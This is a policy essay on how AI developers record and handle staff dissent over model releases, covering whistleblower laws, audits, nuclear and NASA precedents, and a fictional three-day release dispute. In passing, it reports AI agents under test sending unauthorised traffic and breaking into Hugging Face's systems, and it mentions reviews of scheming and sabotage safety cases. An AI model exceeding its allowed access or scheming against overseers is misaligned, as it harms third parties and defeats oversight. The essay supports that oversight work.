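Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The whistleblower section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follows California's. Its clause on an anonymous channel with monthly and quarterly updates matches the one in California's SB 53 almost word for word, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary,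 presents the channel as an improvement on California's law.

Unlike California, Illinois includes its emergency management agency among the protected recipients. It also amended its general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against any employee, not just a covered one, who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith. That amendment doesn't specify a recipient, so it could arguably protect someone who goes to a newspaper. But the AI law has no counterpart to California's rules on the burden of proof and temporary court orders, and it creates no private right to sue, so an employee would have to use the general act. In what seems to be a drafting mistake, the legislators exempted employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, although the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20. A court would probably correct the mistake, but an employee worried about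 disclosure might not want to rely on that.

From 2028 a large developer must pay an independent third party to audit it every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act, but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes.

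The audit covers whether the company has complied with its own framework and with the rules on publication and false statements. The anonymous channel belongs to a different section of the act, so the auditor has no duty to check whether it works. But the auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has empowered the senior staff responsible for them. An auditor could reasonably start there to learn how the company treats disagreement.

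The company must keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. The state receives a redacted copy. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Yet the Illinois General Assembly exempted unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the agency or the Attorney General from public records requests, so it evidently expected the state might obtain some.

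### What New York left out

New York's RAISE Act, as introduced, included a clause on whistleblowers and a requirement for third-party audits. Legislators removed the whistleblower clause in an amendment before the final version, and the final law also omitted the audit requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment replacing its text in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, still protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

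New York's amended text, a bill before the New York State Senate (2026), creates a power that the other two states' laws lack. It sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services and lets it consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The office could propose, without a new law, that developers disclose serious internal disagreement about a model, although a developer might challenge the rule in court.

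### Europe's code asks how the decision was made

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the models are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. A company can show that it meets these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

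In the code's safety chapter, signatories commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. The code gives examples of what this looks like: staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk, they say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and the company acts on reports. The company also doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about these risks that they reasonably believe to be true. These are only examples, so a company could promote a healthy risk culture in other ways.

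A signatory also sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model. In it, the company must justify why the remaining risk is acceptable, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how it decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders' views influenced the decision. OpenAI's newer framework has much the same rule about stating those conditions. If the head of testing opposed the decision, a candid account would mention it, but the code doesn't specifically require this. A company could describe the meetings and sign-offs without saying who argued what. Signatories keep documentation on the model for at least ten years after its release, twice as long as California requires companies to keep the passages they redact.

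Since 2 August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects a wider group than SB 53, including contractors and former staff, and in some circumstances protects people who go public, for instance when nobody acted on an earlier report. Employers must acknowledge an internal report within seven days, give feedback within three months, and keep a record of every report they receive. European law therefore requires companies to record allegations that somebody has broken the rules, but an employee who disputes a judgement that the rules leave to the company may get no protection. The directive may also be of limited help to someone working in California, because EU member states put it into effect through their own national laws.

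### A stalled bill and a one-page accord

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Senator Chuck Grassley, with two other Republicans and three Democrats, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025. The bill would prohibit discrimination against people "reporting AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations". An AI violation would include a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, so an employee would not need to identify a broken rule. The bill would protect both current and former staff. Grassley's office argued in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage them from going to the government.

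Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a worker who won a case could get her job back with double the pay she had lost, according to *S. 1792* on the summary site LegiSletter. In June 2026 the site still listed the bill as with the Senate committee that received it on the day it was introduced, although 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an announcement from Grassley's office. The bill would not require anyone to record a disagreement.

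On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long and voluntary, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models with internal controls, "empower an internal team" to check that those controls work, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and designate an independent board committee to "oversee and receive reports from" the teams and auditors (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

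None of the four layers mentions staff who disagree. The board committee could still help them, because a team that reports directly to directors can include a minority view without first persuading the chief executive. OpenAI's framework does not promise its Safety Advisory Group that ability. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor and sets no testing method, so how much the board committee helps depends on each company. The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

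### What nuclear workers have

Workers at US nuclear plants have had their own federal whistleblower law since 1978. Now numbered Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, it protects employees of plant owners and their contractors who report a suspected violation to their employer or the NRC, or who refuse to do something unlawful after pointing out the problem. A worker who is punished can complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days, and the standard of proof is the same as in SB 53. The main difference is that a nuclear plant needs a licence, whereas no frontier developer needs one to train or release a model. The NRC's own rules also forbid retaliation, and the agency can fine the owner or suspend or revoke the licence. The NRC's quality rules go further on records too. Plant owners must identify and correct safety problems, document the serious ones with their cause and remedy,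 and report them to management, and NRC inspectors can read the files. An engineer's worry about a valve therefore has a good chance of being recorded, but the rules don't guarantee a record of her opinion that managers misjudged how much the valve matters, because they, like the AI laws, cover hazards and violations and not disagreement as such.

### Could an outsider obtain a recorded dissent?

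Suppose that a developer has chosen to keep a file of its staff's objections to a release.

| Rules | Who could obtain the file | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The Attorney General, in a lawsuit | No audit, and companies routinely send the state only summaries of their risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act | The Attorney General, in a lawsuit | No audit, though the new office could add reporting rules |
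| Illinois's SB 315 | The auditor, if the file bears on compliance | The state receives the audit report with redactions |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, by requesting it | The information must be necessary for assessing compliance |
| White House accord | The auditor and the board committee | The company decides what they see |

The Commission has the strongest right to information. It can demand anything it needs to assess whether a company has complied, and it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing or for giving misleading answers. It still has to know what to request, since no company has to disclose the file's existence unprompted.

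In the three states, a company that redacts a published document must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original text for five years. It may redact only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. A company that described a staff dispute in its report therefore could not lawfully cut the passage just to avoid embarrassment or look united. Like Anthropic's own rule on redactions, these limits have no effect if the report never mentioned the dispute.

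An employee who wrote a dissent can also hand it over herself. If she is a covered employee in California and has reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial, no contract can stop her from taking the file to the Attorney General. A dated memo with her reasons and her managers' reply would make a much better report than her memory of a meeting.

A company's lawyers might see that as a reason not to keep such files. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an internal memo contradicting a reassuring system card would be awkward evidence. But the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A company could use a point-by-point reply to the memo to show that it had taken the objection seriously, but it would have little to show if it had filed the memo without a reply.

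Developers can also make a dissent procedure binding on themselves by including it in their published frameworks. If a company promised there to record minority views and attach them to each recommendation, California's Attorney General could seek a penalty if it failed to do so, and from 2028 an Illinois auditor would have to check whether it had complied. This legal risk gives a cautious company a reason to leave the promise out and keep the practice informal.

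## Would nuclear and aerospace dissent procedures work inside an AI developer?

An AI developer that wanted to promise its staff a dissent procedure could copy almost all of the NRC's or NASA's. But those agencies designed theirs for public employees judging hardware that changes slowly, and some parts would not work in a company that releases a new model every few months.

### What is different inside a company

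The NRC regulates reactors that other organizations own, so if one of its engineers correctly objects to a valve, the plant's owner pays for the repair. In an AI company, the managers who rule on an objection work for the firm that loses sales if they accept it. NASA is the closer comparison because it flew its own shuttles, but it is less encouraging because its managers also had a schedule to keep.

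AI companies have no licensing authority above them to catch a bad ruling. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the outside evaluator in OpenAI's proposal for regulation could not block a release. Anthropic published a rival proposal eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse one. Authority within the companies can also be hard to identify. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found it unclear which internal body at one of the developers it graded could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

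Nuclear and aerospace engineers usually know where a limit lies, even when they argue about whether a part meets it. A booster ring, for example, must withstand 1.4 times its greatest load. An AI threshold may depend on whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help. OpenAI determined that its model GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High, the lower of its two thresholds, in biology and chemistry. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi doubted that the model had reached Critical, the higher threshold, but was "not so confident" that it hadn't. Nuclear requirements can be unclear too, and NRC staff argued over the words "safe shutdown". But a panel at an AI developer will more often have to report that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

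The old NRC timetable would be too slow for AI developers' release schedules. It allowed 135 business days, or about 190 calendar days, to decide a differing professional opinion (DPO). *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2024 estimate of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so a case filed on the day of one release could still be open when the next model came out. The NRC's new target of 11 to 21 business days would fit between releases, but evaluators have sometimes had only hours or days to interpret test results, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities.

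A slow review can still be useful after the release, because the next model will probably be more capable and raise the same question. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, call unresolved findings that pass from one model to the next "review debt". A finding can also take months to understand. In their example, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents under test in May 2026 but grasped its wider significance only in July, after an audit. By then the agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A developer therefore needs a fast procedure before release and a slower one afterwards.

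Secrecy is a harder problem for a company than for a government agency. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to private developers, and their records of testing a model on biology may also contain trade secrets and details that would help someone poison people.

The objector has less protection too. US companies can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason, as long as the actual reason is legal. AI companies often pay people partly in shares, so an employee who delays a launch may lower the value of her own shares, and one who loses her job may forfeit those she has not yet earned. Her advantage over a civil servant is that rivals want to hire her. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that objections from staff work partly because companies fear losing talent. This fear protects a sought-after researcher much better than a contractor who grades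 test answers.

### The parts worth copying

The practice of attaching an objection to the draft would carry over almost unchanged wherever there is a draft, and AI developers increasingly have one. One such document is the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent.

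People who write safety cases already call an objection a defeater, meaning a reason why a claim in the argument may be false or badly supported. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters, organised by the part of the argument each one challenges. The objection in one entry is that two claims rest on the same indirect method of testing, not on independent evaluations. Some entries remain open, and a dissent also needs to be able to stay on the record without an agreed answer.

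*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends that the team search its own argument for defeaters, then give it to colleagues who did not help build it, and finally to outsiders. The team revises the argument after each round. These revisions strengthen the argument but can erase the objection, as happens with the letters of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, so the company should keep every version and the objection in the objector's own words. It should also record the objection before it acts. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a challenge logged afterwards shows only that somebody heard the dissent, not that it could have changed anything.

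NASA's joint memo, a shared statement of the facts, suits AI evaluations rather well because many of the facts are easy to check. McCaslin and colleagues list 28 things a report should disclose about each test, such as the exact version of the model, the safeguards active at the time and how the testers recruited people for comparison. Two colleagues who disagree about a model's danger could fill in most of that list in an afternoon. The company should not require them to agree on everything, because a manager could then stall by refusing to sign. After a few hours, each side could list the facts it disputes.

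Requiring a named official to reply to dissent is the part of the nuclear and aerospace procedures that would take the least effort to adopt, and it would probably achieve the most. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks already specify who decides, so only the duty to reply is missing. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the record to name a person rather than a committee, and to show whether that person accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge.

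Under this proposal, if a decision turns out badly, reviewers would judge the official on how he made it, not on the outcome. They would check whether he disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and avoided retaliating against the critic. Without such a rule, officials may learn to avoid hard cases, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by turning away the sickest patients.

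**Review by people who were not involved.** *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes an NRC-style procedure for a project in which the US government would build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. Three people, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, would review the case. The paper suggests drawing them from the project's internal auditors. The objector could stay anonymous by having a surrogate represent her, and she could appeal.

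Internal auditors could give a dissent panel some independence from a launch, because they report directly to the board, but they may know little about virology. Gomez and colleagues describe specialists in AI safety as scarce and tests of the models themselves as the most expensive kind of audit. One of their options, an in-house chief auditor working with outside specialists, would suit a dissent panel. The specialists would have to agree to confidentiality terms in advance, because three days is too short to negotiate access. Anthropic made a similar arrangement in autumn 2026, when it agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", except to categories such as the design of its models, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

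Outside reviewers can find gaps in a developer's safety argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes important gaps in Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning pursuing its own goals while deceiving the people who oversee it. The reviewers attributed the gaps to the state of the whole field.

**An appeal to the board.** A full appeal would rarely finish before a release, and few directors could judge a biology study. Notifying the board is much easier. A company could copy NASA's rule and send each objection to the chair of the board's safety committee on the day someone files it, and let the chair hold the release for a few days. A full appeal makes most sense for a decision that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because a developer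 can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but cannot recall copies from other people's. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly would require more than a simple majority of the board for decisions that may be irreversible.

McCaslin and colleagues propose that every report on chemical and biological tests state whether notable disagreements arose. At present, when a report mentions no disagreement, readers can't tell whether there was any. To meet the standard fully, a report would also summarise any dispute and how the company handled it, including, for instance, whether senior leaders knew of it before they decided. The developer would redact sensitive details from the published report and give them to an independent body, which would add its own statement.

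METR already does something close to this. Its published review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 sets out METR's disagreements and describes the redactions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise. However, public criticism may discourage developers from sharing their safety cases, as the reviewers of DeepMind's case acknowledged. Rosenbacke and colleagues would reduce this risk by publishing only a summary, but would never allow a company to hide that the full record exists.

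### Three days before a release

In this fictional example, a developer plans to release a model at 10 am on a Friday. The developer's framework requires extra safeguards if a model gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat, and the draft finding is that this model falls below that threshold. The finding is based mainly on a study in which novices attempted a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure. Seven of the 20 who used the model succeeded, compared with four of the 20 who had only the internet. The gap was 15 percentage points, and the company had decided beforehand that a gap of 30 would count as crossing the threshold.

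On Tuesday morning, one of the company's biology evaluators files a one-page objection. Her first reason is that, with groups of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −12 to +42 points, so the result is compatible with both no help and far more help than the threshold allows. Her second reason is that the novices used a version of the model five weeks older than the one going on sale. The new version scores 61% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and the old one scored 48%.

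She asks the company to change "below" to "not ruled out" and to postpone the release until it has repeated the study. She also writes that she would change her mind if a repeat with 70 people in each group found a gap of 15 points or less, because the interval would then end just below 30.

| Time | What happens | What the board's safety chair has |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 10 am | The evaluator files, and the company attaches her page to the draft finding | Her page, in her own words |
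| Tuesday, 6 pm | She and the head of evaluations sign a list of agreed and disputed facts | The list |
| Wednesday, 9 am, to Thursday, noon | Three people who did not work on the assessment review it | Their report, including any split |
| Thursday, 6 pm | The deciding official must reply in writing | The reply, 16 hours before release |
| Friday, 10 am | The company releases the model, unless the chair holds it for up to five days | The complete file |

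The two colleagues agree on all the numbers and agree that nobody has run the study with the new version. They disagree about whether the troubleshooting score is evidence about novices.

The reviewers are an outside biosecurity specialist, a statistician from another team and an internal auditor. All three accept that the study is too small. The statistician and the auditor think the model is probably below the threshold anyway, but the specialist does not. They can't settle the disagreement because a larger study would take weeks.

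The official changes the finding to "not ruled out", which makes the extra safeguards compulsory. He refuses to postpone the release. His reasons are that the safeguards are ready and that the company can withdraw the model within hours if they fail. He promises the larger study within eight weeks. The evaluator adds a sentence to the file saying that she still disagrees, because her colleagues have tested the safeguards on the new version for only two days. The chair reads all this on Thursday night and lets the release go ahead. The system card includes this paragraph:

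> A member of our biology team disputed a draft finding that this model was below our threshold, because the study of novices was small and used an earlier version of the model. Three reviewers who had not worked on the assessment agreed that the study could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. We changed the finding, applied the safeguards the threshold requires and will repeat the study with 70 people in each group. Our colleague would have preferred to delay the release. We have left out details of the laboratory tasks. An outside institute has read the full file and confirms that the omissions do not alter this account.

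The evaluator got the safeguards without having to prove that the model was dangerous, whereas Thiokol's managers had wanted Boisjoly to prove that the launch was unsafe. The company kept its release date, but the model will refuse some legitimate biologists' questions. If the official had insisted on "below", he would have had to explain in writing how a study consistent with a gap of 42 points ruled out one of 30.

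The weak point is the timetable. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, three of eight safety staff dissent, an outside panel takes three days, and the leaders take two more. Even those five days would not fit between Tuesday and Friday. The evaluator objected late because the results arrived late, so a rule that testing must end two weeks before release would help her more than a faster panel would. The deadline also has to bind the official. If he hasn't replied by Friday morning, the release should be postponed. Otherwise, managers will soon learn that waiting is the easiest way to deal with an objection.

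### Five arguments against keeping a file

Lawyers may object that the dissent file will turn up in court. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation, health care and cybersecurity to argue that transparency reduces the liability of responsible developers. That argument is limited to responsible developers, and a file showing that managers brushed aside a correct warning would hurt the company, as it should. But a company without a file still leaves evidence, because its staff argue in emails and chat channels that a court can order it to produce, and those messages would contain the objection without the considered reply.

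Another worry is that a form will replace frank discussion. People might file objections instead of raising them with colleagues, or managers might respond to every doubt by telling people to fill in the form. This worry has some merit, especially for a small team that settles most things in conversation. The NRC dealt with it by requiring people to talk before filing. The safety-case method handles it better, because the team holds regular sessions to look for flaws in its own argument, which makes finding them part of the job. A company would then need the formal procedure only for objections that those sessions didn't resolve. It could also publish the figure that Rosenbacke and colleagues consider most informative, the number of decisions that changed after a challenge.

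The best-supported objection is that the company will single out anyone who dissents. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, the company said they had broken rules on handling sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. All three had raised concerns inside OpenAI about model designs that would be harder for people to monitor, and Balesni had discussed a proposal against such designs with a board member. Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. Korbak said colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns, which could be true even if the company had good grounds for the dismissals.

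According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta has undermined a reasonable whistleblowing policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. A dissent procedure would not have prevented either case, but it would give an investigator a dated file to compare with any later complaints about the employee. It could also set the rules for talking to outside reviewers that Korbak wants companies to write.

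Hiding objectors' names gives them limited protection in a team of eight, where everyone will recognise whose argument it is. Rosenbacke and colleagues would show the names only to an outside supervisor, and Hastings-Woodhouse would use the surrogate. The internal auditors could protect objectors better by making a neutral check on their later careers.

Some people would go further and give the head of safety a veto, but then the executive making the appointment has a reason to choose somebody who will never use it. A perceptive adviser without a veto may do more good than a compliant one who has it. Rosenbacke and colleagues try to solve this by giving the veto to an outside supervisor whom the laboratories pay jointly and no single laboratory can dismiss. They compare this to a rocket launch, where one "no-go" is enough to stop it. That is how a countdown works, but at the readiness review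 for Discovery in 2006, NASA's Administrator decided to go ahead despite two "no-go" votes.

A weaker power held by many people is harder to undermine through appointments, because a company can choose a compliant head of safety but can't easily choose only compliant evaluators. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests letting any member of the technical staff briefly halt a training run, with each extension requiring more senior approval, and admits that someone might abuse this power for sabotage. The right to force a reply and hold a release for a few days similarly gives many people a limited power.

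Finally, rivals will not wait while a developer resolves an objection. OpenAI accepts that requiring safety cases slows its releases, although it says they give it more confidence, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家 on a policy statement of November 2026. But if a developer made a major release every 110 days, and one in three drew an objection that delayed it by five days, the company would lose five or six days a year. By comparison, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a single security incident in September 2026. Competition is a much stronger argument against an open-ended veto, which one determined reviewer could use to delay a release for months.

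No dissent form can handle the largest disagreement inside Anthropic and OpenAI, which is over whether to continue developing the most advanced models at all. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that researchers and executives at both companies are divided on this question. An employee who wants the whole company to stop has no particular finding to dispute. Like the signatories of the Voyager Declaration at NASA, she would be appealing to the people who chose the policy.
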